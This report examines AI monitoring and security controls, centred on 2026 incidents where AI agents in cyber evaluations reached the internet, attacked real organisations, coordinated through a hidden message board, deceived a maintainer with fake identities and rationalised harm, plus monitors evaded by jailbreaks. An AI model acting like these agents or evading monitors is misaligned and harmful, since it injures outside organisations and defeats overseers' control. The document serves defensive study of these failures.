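Recall is probably the hardest factor to measure. The 83% recall of Anthropic's permission classifier comes from such a small sample that the true figure could be anywhere from about 70% to 91%. A monitor that Anthropic uses during training reliably detected about 90% of known reward hacks, according to Charnock and colleagues. When a model could read the monitor's reasoning and repeatedly rewrite its hacks, about 40% of them fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard. But METR's researcher fooled the company's internal monitors with basic jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's rules), even when the monitors had a warning about the attack.

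Many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Yet monika_j and Hobbhahn write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026) that monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own models. The paper proposes that independent evaluators test whether a developer's monitors cover all internal use, would detect a rogue agent and are themselves trustworthy.

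Written reasoning may also become less useful to monitors. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic found its Mythos 5.2 model much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes tools that read a model's internals more urgent, and Lindsey's team at Anthropic has shifted towards safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

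The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes an Anthropic translation tool with two parts. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards a close match between the original and rebuilt activations. A description could help with the rebuilding and still mislead a human reader, which is another reason to test such tools on confirmed cases.

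METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests that measured performance could help determine how much monitoring a powerful agent needs. The hotel company could apply the same idea to permissions, widening them only as its monitor performs better on realistic tests. For now, the company would do better to add a monitor while still withholding the key to the customer database than to rely on the monitor alone.

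### What the baseline controls gain from the tools

Reviewing logs also requires the advanced tools, because agents produce far more text than people can read. One person spending ten minutes on each of the 141,006 evaluation runs in the review mentioned earlier would need about 23,500 hours, or roughly 13 years of full-time work. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. This cost about $400,000, and the agents were often unreliable.

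A case at Anthropic shows how missing log entries can weaken monitoring and how stored conversations can allow a later check. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk report, describes a classifier for biological risks that never ran on one data pipeline between May 2025 and April 2026. A setting meant for internal tests had turned off both blocking and the classifier's log entries, so nothing reached human reviewers. The pipeline handled 133 million conversations from about 50,000 people. Because Anthropic had kept the conversations, it could later scan them with an AI model. People then checked 62 conversations that the model had marked as high-risk and found no misuse that gave attackers practical help.

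Anthropic could scan the conversations only because it had stored them, and it needed the model to search so many. But a much simpler check, counting the conversations the classifier had processed, would probably have revealed the fault within a day, because the count would have been zero.

Trying out a monitor also shows what the logs lack. Suppose the hotel company uses a monitor to check whether an engineer authorised each file deletion in last week's logs. If the logs contain the commands but not the engineers' requests, the monitor can't determine this, but the company can add the missing field and run the monitor again. METR and Redwood found similar gaps at OpenAI and had to ask for more complete transcripts. A company that waits for perfect logs before it tries a monitor may spend months collecting details that no one needs.

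## What did the evaluation incidents of summer 2026 show?

In summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that agents in their own security tests had attacked real organisations or tried to deceive real people. Meta, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed misbehaving agents, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI cases are the most useful for deciding which controls should come first, because all three published timelines.

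The agents were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer system and retrieve hidden data, the flag. Testers usually switch off the filters that block hacking in released models, to see what a model can do without them. The exercise gives the agent a reason to attack whatever it can reach, and little except the test environment stops it. Ordinary use is probably much less dangerous. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a later experiment in which running a model with the instructions and software of the company's consumer product could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold.

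### Anthropic: a connection nobody knew about

Anthropic's prompts told its models that they had no internet access. But *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that some of the test machines had a live internet connection that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, a partner that built some of its test environments, knew about, because of a misunderstanding between them.

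Anthropic kept transcripts of what its models wrote and did, but it didn't check most of them. Anthropic says it watched some high-risk tests in real time and generally ran automated reviews on a sample of the rest afterwards.

Anthropic found the problem because of another company's incident. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By the next day, it had found three incidents across six of 141,006 runs. The earliest dated from April, about three months earlier. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

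In one incident, four runs of the same test attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so it was available. In the third, the model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

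Anthropic did not discover a fourth incident, from January, until August. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had used AI agents to find the transcripts worth reviewing, and that the agents missed a set with internet access. Staff came across the set while assembling records for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which left 9.2 million, or about 2%. An AI model reviewed those and found no further incidents of similar severity.

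Anthropic took six weeks to revise its view of the models' motives. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure, because the models had repeatedly written that the systems they were attacking were simulated. In September, it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. Further tests suggested that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. But Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended, and a working network block would have stopped them under either explanation.

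### AISI: internet access on purpose

AISI deliberately gave its agents access to the open internet because they needed to download tools and because it wanted to test them under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a sandbox separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it.

The institute ran its challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

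In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several online identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general network monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run, isolated the machines involved and declared a security incident.

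This was the fastest response of the three, but the agents' unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, up to three days before the alert. The kind of connection the agent used, not the fake identities, triggered the alert. An agent that deceived the same people over an ordinary connection might have continued longer.

The institute's rate of 10 runs in 122, about 8%, isn't comparable to Anthropic's six in 141,006. The institute's figure comes from one difficult challenge in which agents had open internet access, while Anthropic's covers many tests, most of which probably had no working connection.

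### OpenAI: a barrier that failed

OpenAI isolated its agents in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, but the agents could install software through a shared internal package service that was connected to the internet. They found previously unknown flaws in that service. They also used it to leave each other messages, although they were supposed to work separately.

OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence of events, with times in UTC:

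| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left messages for each other, then reached the internet | An internal team saw signs of both in late May |
| 26 and 27 June | Gained administrator rights over the package service | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue |
| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff opened a security incident, repaired the service and restarted the evaluations |
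| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 16 and 17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed an attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research systems | A security tool raised an alert at 12:03, and staff began stopping runs at 17:37 |
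| 20 and 21 July | | OpenAI connected the two events, told Hugging Face and informed the public |

Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board in July and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

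OpenAI had several chances to intervene, and the first signs came more than six weeks before the breach. Responders to the June alert worked out that agents in a cyber evaluation were using the package service as a message board, yet the evaluation continued. Eight days later, the leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They treated the incident as a damaged service and fixed the flaws they had found. The evaluations restarted on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

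OpenAI had also given many agents one shared credential for the package service and let them write files there, so they could build their first message board without exploiting a security flaw. Staff removed the shared credential in early July, but Wijk and colleagues note that agents built the next board with only the basic permissions required to install packages. Stricter permissions would probably have delayed the agents' cooperation but might not have prevented it.

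The last delay also did harm. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. During that time, at 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI says that none of this affected its customers' data. Afterwards the company paused some training, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company delayed the release of its Astra model.

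### Would a reasoning monitor have prevented the breach?

OpenAI's reasoning monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding work but weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI says the system it had deployed by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

Agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July and first obtained data from inside Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, about 76 hours later. A monitor could therefore have missed everything for the first two days and still given a day's warning.

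It would also have had many chances to raise an alert. Over 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of its first message. Suppose a poor monitor had only a 5% chance of flagging each of them, independently of the others. The chance of at least one alert would be:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

The agents were also often candid. One wrote that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized". A monitor might still have missed all 50 for one shared reason, so the true probability could be lower than calculated.

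But OpenAI made its claim with hindsight. When it reviewed old transcripts, it tuned its monitor to catch more of the behaviour seen in this incident, and it doesn't say how much of that tuning went into the system behind the claim. A monitor tuned to detect a known attack may do much worse on a different one. OpenAI also gives no figure for false alarms. If the same monitor would have paged staff forty times that week about harmless runs, the real alert would have been easier to dismiss. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim, because the METR and Redwood investigation's scope did not include checking OpenAI's own account.

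Anthropic ran a similar test on its own incidents. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious package incident, which Anthropic considers its most worrying. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify its actions as harmless.

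AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the institute's test as a simulation and found more of this kind of reasoning. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets weren't real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The study warns that such justifications could make monitoring harder.

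An alert also has to lead to a decision. OpenAI's ordinary security tool raised one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. That is a much longer warning than OpenAI claims for its reasoning monitor. Staff traced the alert to the right evaluation but let the evaluation continue. A second alert on 10 July might have had the same result. A reasoning monitor would probably have detected the agents in time, but it's much less certain that detection would have protected Hugging Face.

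### Which control would have stopped each incident?

| | Anthropic | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on access | Isolation, left open by mistake | Sandbox around internal systems, with open internet access | Sandboxes with no direct internet access, but with a shared package service |
| Records | Transcripts, mostly checked by sample | Transcripts and network traffic | Transcripts, with gaps, and security logs |
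| What revealed the problem | A review after OpenAI's disclosure | General network monitoring | General security monitoring |
| Time unnoticed | About three months for the earliest of the first three, and seven for the fourth | Up to three days | Eight days after the breach began, despite earlier warnings |
| Time from alert to stopping | The runs had already ended | Within an hour | More than five and a half hours before stops began |
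| Control most likely to have stopped it | A connection test before each run | Limits on what agents could send, plus live monitoring | Stopping in June until staff understood the cause, with live monitoring as a second defence |

Anthropic's case is the clearest argument for starting with basic controls. Before each run, a short script on the test machine could have tried to contact an outside website and cancelled the run if it connected. This check requires no AI and takes a few seconds. The hotel-software company could run the same check every evening before its coding agent starts work.

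A better prompt would have been less reliable because models respond differently to signs that an attack is unauthorised. When Anthropic replayed parts of the attack on the company that shared a name with the fictional target, clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model involved much less likely to continue. But in AISI's simulation, Mythos 5 attacked just as often when researchers repeatedly told it that its target was a real person unconnected with the test, The Indian Express reports.

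Disconnecting the agents from the internet would have changed what AISI was testing. AISI could have restricted them to downloading tools from approved sites, and a rule that blocked them from creating accounts, posting messages or submitting code would probably have stopped the worst case. But an agent that can fetch any web page can often send information in the same request, so such rules are hard to make complete. An evaluation that needs realistic internet access, as this one did, therefore needs both access limits and a live monitor that can judge the agents' actions from the beginning.

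At OpenAI, the agents got past a barrier that was in place, so checking that the sandbox was configured correctly might well have found nothing wrong. Removing the package service from the sandboxes would have closed the route they used, and OpenAI did this after the breach. Before the breach, the company had reason to keep the service because its agents needed it for ordinary work. The easiest control that could have worked was a rule to stop an evaluation when its agents leave the limits set for them, and to restart it only when someone can explain how they did so. But that rule depends on someone noticing, and the events of 8 to 13 July went undetected. Better escalation and live monitoring would both have been worth having.

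All three organisations had also given agents tasks that the agents couldn't complete as intended. In AISI's test, some prompts misled agents into believing that the only solutions lay outside the permitted scope. In Anthropic's January incident, the model tried to abandon its task but had no way to do so. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in OpenAI's evaluation, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

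Checking that tasks are solvable and giving agents a way to stop are baseline controls that take little effort. They won't always be enough, since some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. Removing every unsolved task would also remove the hardest ones, which testers need to find out how capable a new model is.

Three cases can't show how often each control works. An organisation whose sandbox held has no incident to publish, so published incidents make barriers look less effective than they are. An organisation that hasn't searched its transcripts also has nothing to publish, which was Anthropic's position until 23 July.

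### The rules adopted since

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for all training and evaluations that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its Astra models, the requirement covers all tool use. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let an evaluation continue after an alert, and knowing what caused the alert isn't enough. In June, they had instead looked for a reason to stop the evaluation and didn't find one that seemed sufficient.

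The rule would also have helped on 19 July. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and they then have 30 minutes to decide. After the alert at 12:03, the runs would have paused by 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before agents read the stored secrets. However, OpenAI describes the 30-minute limit as part of its reasoning-monitor system, while the alerts in June and July came from an ordinary security tool. The company is developing common escalation triggers for both kinds of alert, and it should apply the same time limit to both.

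OpenAI has also blocked high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, though some may use a controlled store of web content. These workloads run behind two separate layers of network isolation, so one flaw shouldn't be enough to let an agent out. The company is specifying who may stop a run and who must approve restarting it, and is building tools that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

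Anthropic presented its new rules to every partner that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and follows them itself. Partners should verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and confirm that each challenge can be solved. They should also run a live monitor that is given the scope of the exercise, reads the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that goes beyond that scope. If a test of an unreleased model needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the partner to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop such a run.

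AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and better-designed tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that all three changes were in place and that most evaluations could resume. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation. Three weeks later, AISI (2026) said in its follow-up on the incident that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

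None of the three organisations finished its access controls before starting on monitors. They stopped the risky work, improved both, and then resumed in stages. This supports requiring basic controls before allowing dangerous tests, but not postponing monitors until those controls are complete. It is evidence of what the organisations considered prudent rather than what works, because the new rules have been in use for only a few months and the organisations have published no figures on how often they stop a run.

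A smaller company can copy most of these rules, but not the one about paging people at night. The hotel-software company has only one security engineer, so it needs a circuit breaker instead, and the agent should stay stopped until the engineer has read the log in the morning.

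## Do security programmes that start with the basics prevent more harm?

The rules that Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI adopted after the summer's incidents are only a few months old. Schemes that set out which ordinary computer security measures to adopt first have existed for much longer, and some have data on how the organisations that followed them fared.

### How staged schemes set their order

In September 2026, the NSA released a guide to defending networks against attackers who use AI. It ranks protections by effectiveness and sorts them into tiers, from Tier 0, for quick gains, to Tier 3 (NSA, 2026). According to WaterISAC's *NSA Releases Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene to Counter AI-Enhanced Targeting* (2026), Tier 0 includes a network inventory, patching (installing fixes for known software flaws) and phishing-resistant sign-in, such as a hardware key that a fake website can't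 copy. Later steps work towards dividing the network into segments and monitoring it continuously. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, recommends the tiers to utilities with few resources because the early actions are simple and effective.

The inventory is included because a company can't patch a server it has forgotten, and the hotel-software company can't limit an agent if nobody knows that an engineer installed it.

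The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit, takes a different approach and sorts its 153 safeguards into three implementation groups (CIS, 2021). Help Net Security's *Cyber defense* says the groups reflect difficulty and cost, with the first group as the minimum for every organisation and the foundation for the other two. According to CIS, many safeguards in the first group are processes that organisations often need before they can add more technical safeguards. The order therefore also reflects which safeguards depend on others.

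Australia's Essential Eight is a set of security strategies, including patching, backups and limits on administrator accounts, each measured at a maturity level from 0 to 3. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2025) advises organisations to reach the same level in all eight before moving to a higher one. ASD's *Essential Eight Maturity Model FAQ* (2023) explains that under its earlier approach, some organisations took a few strategies to a high level and neglected the others. Under the current advice, a company at Level 3 for backups and Level 1 for patching has finished only Level 1.

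Organisations that have completed a stage can also fall out of compliance when the requirements change. Since November 2023, organisations at every maturity level have had to fix or mitigate critical flaws within 48 hours of the vendor's disclosure. The consultancy Virtuelle Group reports that clients who believed they had reached Level 2 missed this requirement more often than any other.

The Australian rule probably suits the hotel company best, because the company would bring the log, the access limits and the reporting procedure to a modest level before strengthening any one of them further. Otherwise, the company's engineer could spend a month making the agent's log impossible to alter while the agent still used an account with an engineer's full access.

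### Coverage on paper

CIS evaluated its own first group in 2021. CIS identified the five main attack types from Verizon's annual report on data breaches and listed the techniques that each one uses, based on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It then checked which of those techniques its safeguards defend against. The results that CIS published for the first group were:

| Attack type | Techniques that the first group defends against |
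|---|---|
| Malware | 77% |
| Ransomware | 78% |
| Targeted intrusions | 83% |
| Web application hacking | 86% |
| Misuse by insiders | 86% |

CIS reports that the figure for ransomware rises to 92% with all the safeguards in place. By this measure, the first group provides about 85% of the full list's protection against ransomware.

But the study counts the attack techniques that safeguards cover, so it doesn't measure how many breaches they prevent. It assumes that an organisation's safeguards work, and it can't show how often attackers use each technique. The same coverage can also give very different levels of protection, depending on how many options the attacker has.

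Suppose an attack needs five steps, and the defender blocks each technique with a probability of 78%, independently of the others. The attacker knows k interchangeable techniques for every step, so the defender secures a step only by blocking all k of them. The chance of stopping the attack at one or more steps is:

P(stop) = 1 − (1 − 0.78^k)^5

If an attacker has one technique to try at each step, the defender stops 99.95% of attacks. That falls to 96% with three techniques per step and 35% with ten. A criminal who follows a script resembles the attacker with one technique. A capable agent that keeps trying alternatives is closer to the attacker with ten, although its failed attempts also give the defender more chances to notice it.

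### Fewer insurance claims

Insurance claims are a more direct measure of harm. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, which began in 2014, certifies organisations that have five controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, malware protection and prompt updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body verifies the answers. A higher certificate, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing. Organisations must renew either certificate every year.

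Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, cites 2022 claims data showing that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than those with the same insurance policy but no certificate. A later figure of 92% comes from the provider of the free insurance included with certification, according to *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a post by Anne W, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A 2026 UK government press release described the 92% figure as "proving it works".

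The figure doesn't prove that, because careful organisations may be more likely to get certified. Suppose the certificate has no effect at all. Each year, 1% of careful firms and 5% of careless firms make a claim. If 90% of certified firms are careful and only 10% of uncertified firms are, the claim rates are:

certified: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%

uncertified: 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.6%

Certified firms would make about 70% fewer claims even though the certificate did nothing. These figures are invented and the split is extreme, but they show how much of an 80% difference selection alone could produce.

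Certified organisations may have differed from others before they were certified. The Record reports that fewer than 1% of eligible British organisations held a certificate in early 2024, so those that did were unusual. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. Most holders thought they would probably have adopted the controls anyway, and according to the evaluation, such organisations may already be more inclined towards security. Holders also rated their concern about an attack higher, at 5.8 out of 10 against 3.7 for the others, although certification may have made them more aware of the danger.

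On the other hand, 35% of certificate holders said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. A firm that certifies to win a contract isn't necessarily more careful than its competitors. A better test would compare claims by these firms with claims by similar firms that never bid for such contracts. An even better one would offer free certification to a random half of a group of small firms and track both halves for several years.

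The survey's opinion data can't establish whether the controls prevent harm. Among certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection, but organisations without certificates were similarly confident about their own security. Of the holders who used the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, only 8% had noticed fewer incidents, and 57% said it was too hard to tell.

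### Studies that compare specific controls

The most useful independent evidence is *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024), a peer-reviewed review of 18 studies of real organisations facing real attackers. Eleven of the studies came from industry and seven from academia. Woods and Seymour extracted 128 measured effects and looked for controls that ranked highly in more than one study.

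Reducing the attack surface came first. This means leaving an attacker less to work with, for example by closing unused network ports and removing unnecessary software. Fast patching came second. In one insurer's data, firms that used software its vendor no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim.

The insurance broker Marsh compared eleven controls using questionnaires and claims records. A higher number in this table means a stronger association with fewer claims:

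| Control | Marsh's result |
|---|---|
| Hardening (secure settings and fewer exposed services) | 5.58 |
| Management of privileged accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of individual machines | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor sign-in | 1.44 |

General logging and monitoring ranked fourth, just behind the monitoring of individual machines. These results suggest that a company should limit access before adding a monitor, but that monitoring is also important. The decimals make the ranking look more certain than it is, because Marsh tested each control separately and didn't account for a firm's other controls.

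A Microsoft study found that multi-factor sign-in, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, cut the risk to individual accounts by 99%. Yet the same control came last of the eleven in Marsh's comparison of whole organisations. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies may apply it inconsistently, or that Marsh's larger clients face more skilled attackers. They conclude that how an organisation implements a control probably matters more than whether it has one. A yes-or-no checklist would not record how well each control is implemented.

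The review also reports that organisations with multi-factor sign-in paid the ransom in 69% of ransomware cases, while organisations without it paid in 81%. Multi-factor sign-in doesn't help restore lost files, so the difference is more likely due to selection. Organisations that use it are probably better run in general and so recover more easily.

Commercial interests may also have biased the findings. Woods and Seymour both had ties to Coalition, a cyber insurer whose data the review includes, and Microsoft was assessing a feature of its own product. But this bias is less likely in the strongest results, because they favour work that an IT team can do with free guidance, which gives the industry little to sell.

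The review also gives reasons to be cautious about high scores in simulations. Researchers picked 200 known vulnerabilities at random, found that 137 affected their model companies, and calculated that the Cyber Essentials controls would fully or partly mitigate 98.5% of those. But they assumed companies install patches on time, and many don't. Real attackers also choose their targets, and they exploit only about 5% of known vulnerabilities.

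This evidence compares organisations that have a control with organisations that lack it, so it doesn't test the order in which controls are adopted. A test of order would compare companies that finished the basics before buying advanced tools with companies that did both at once. The evidence supports having the basics and gives some support to funding them first when money is short, but it doesn't show that a company should postpone installing a monitor.

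### Do the results apply to capable agents?

Most of these results come from attacks by people, often with ordinary tools. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* describes the scheme's threat model as an attack from the internet using publicly known tools. Pye Tait Consulting notes that the scheme doesn't address advanced, targeted attacks.

Attackers who use AI may still look for the same weaknesses. DSIT (2026), the UK's technology ministry, described an open letter in which ministers warned that AI can now find flaws and help exploit them far faster than a year earlier. They said the targets often remain the same: unpatched systems, weak credentials and poor governance. The five Cyber Essentials controls came from an analysis of attacks in which capable groups had succeeded with fairly ordinary techniques.

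The NSA checked its recommendations against attack plans and vulnerabilities generated by AI, WaterISAC reports. This is more relevant than data on past criminals, but it doesn't show whether the recommendations would stop a real attack, because an agent can change its plan when a route is blocked. The NSA warns that its protections don't cover every possible attack and shouldn't be an organisation's only defence.

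Faster attacks make some basics more valuable and others less so. Patching within a week may have been quick enough when attackers needed a month to exploit a new flaw, but it is too slow if they need a day. Removing an exposed service protects a company however fast attackers work.

An agent that the company runs itself is a different problem. Phishing-resistant sign-in doesn't stop the hotel company's agent, because the agent already has a valid key. Patching fixes known flaws, but OpenAI's agents got out through flaws that nobody had reported. Insiders are the closest comparison in the older data, and the findings on hardening and controls on privileged accounts seem most likely to carry over, because both measures reduce what a trusted user can reach, whether an employee or an agent. The size of the benefit against agents is still unknown.

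### Baselines written for AI

Several organisations have adapted ordinary security advice to AI systems. RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) adds controls for each phase of a system's life to the baseline mentioned earlier, and its tool recommends controls based on a user's answers. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* puts least privilege, log storage that nobody can change, continuous security monitoring and training in incident reporting in the design phase, before development begins.

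Within each phase, RAND orders the controls by how many threats each one addresses and how much weight it gave those threats. The order is a judgement about likely benefit, not a measurement of prevented incidents, and RAND offers it as a starting point. RAND's choice to introduce runtime monitoring and anomaly detection only at deployment already looks doubtful, because the agents of summer 2026 attacked real organisations during evaluations, which RAND places in the development phase. Its table of controls does include checks on a model's output during development, which might have caught part of that behaviour.

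CIS published a workbook in July 2026 that applies its safeguards to models, agents and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. CIS (2026) has three domains: visibility and governance of assets, secure software and supply chains, and data protection. It covers agents' access to tools and monitoring of their activity and permissions. A company that already uses the CIS list would find this workbook the easiest to adopt.

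*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary NIST draft that covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It follows the six functions of NIST's general security framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST was also developing control overlays, which adapt its large catalogue of security controls to AI systems.

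ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard for AI security, groups 13 principles by phase, from design to the end of a system's life. The four baselines put the same controls in different places:

| Baseline | Access limits | Logging | Incident response | Model testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Every phase | Every phase | Every phase | Every phase |
| CIS workbook | Agents' tools and permissions | Monitoring of activity and data flows | Not a separate domain | Not a separate domain |
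| NIST profile | Protect | Protect, with monitoring under detect | Respond | Identify |
| ETSI standard | Development | Maintenance | Development | Development |

These differences are of little help in deciding what to do first. NIST intends its functions to operate at the same time, so an organisation doesn't need to finish "protect" before starting "respond". In the ETSI standard, a phase shows where a duty mainly belongs. A developer who read the phases as a schedule would start logging only after release and would have no records of its tests. The hotel company should start logging with its agent's first trial run.

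The AI baselines include mostly the same controls but let each organisation decide the order in which to adopt them. They are too new for anyone to have measured whether organisations that follow them have fewer incidents.

### Why the highest stage has to begin early

Some controls take so long to build that an organisation has to start them before it has finished the easier ones. The clearest example is RAND's five security levels, each matched to a more capable attacker than the last. A 2024 RAND report defined the levels for model weights, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended them to the techniques and know-how behind AI models.

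For this kind of knowledge, the two lowest levels are good security habits that most organisations could adopt quickly. The third adds formal data classification, network segmentation and programmes to detect disloyal insiders. The top two may require isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise any organisation that might eventually need those levels to plan the slow parts now, even if it won't finish them for years.

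The reasons are more specific in Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft for the highest level, Security Level 5. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The task force behind it wants AI developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Its first version concentrates on slow items that nobody can add at short notice:

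- **Buildings.** Secure areas need controlled entrances and shielding against signals that leak from equipment.
- **Chips.** AI chips need built-in protections that work even if an attacker controls the host computer. Manufacturers take years to develop such features, so a developer has to ask for them while the chip is still in design.
- **People.** Staff with the most sensitive access need deep vetting, and private companies may not be able to do enough without government help.

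Many of these measures are baseline controls. For example, the draft would physically limit how much data can leave the area that holds the model's weights. Copying out 2 terabytes of weights over a connection limited to 1 megabit per second would take about 185 days. Baseline controls can be expensive or slow to put in place, and a programme that treats "basics first" as "easy things first" would leave this one until last.

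Finishing the basics first can make a slower security project miss its target date. Suppose, as an invented example, that a secure building takes 33 months and the basics take 18. A developer that began both in March 2026 would have its building in December 2028. If it started the building only after finishing the basics, the building would be ready in June 2030, after the task force's target.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much remains to be invented. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers can already build Security Level 5 centres with proven technology, but those centres would only run finished models. Training is harder to secure, partly because it may involve several sites, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether anyone can adequately secure long-distance links between them. Proven technology also saves research time but doesn't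 speed up construction.

Official guidance may arrive too late to help with the security measures that take longest to put in place. NIST's draft on AI data centres covers the computing environment and leaves buildings, power and cooling, supply chains and staff to a related project, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). Work on different security levels is at least proceeding in parallel. The agenda for a July workshop, published by NIST (2026), lists talks on the Security Level 5 draft and on a RAND standard for Level 3 in the same session. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends developing a standard in phases, beginning with current best practice. This is sensible for writing a standard, but a developer that waited for the last phase before choosing a site would probably lose years.

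Even logging can depend on early decisions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods used in office networks may not handle the volume of data in an AI data centre. A developer that doesn't plan for this during design may be unable to record the traffic it later needs to inspect.

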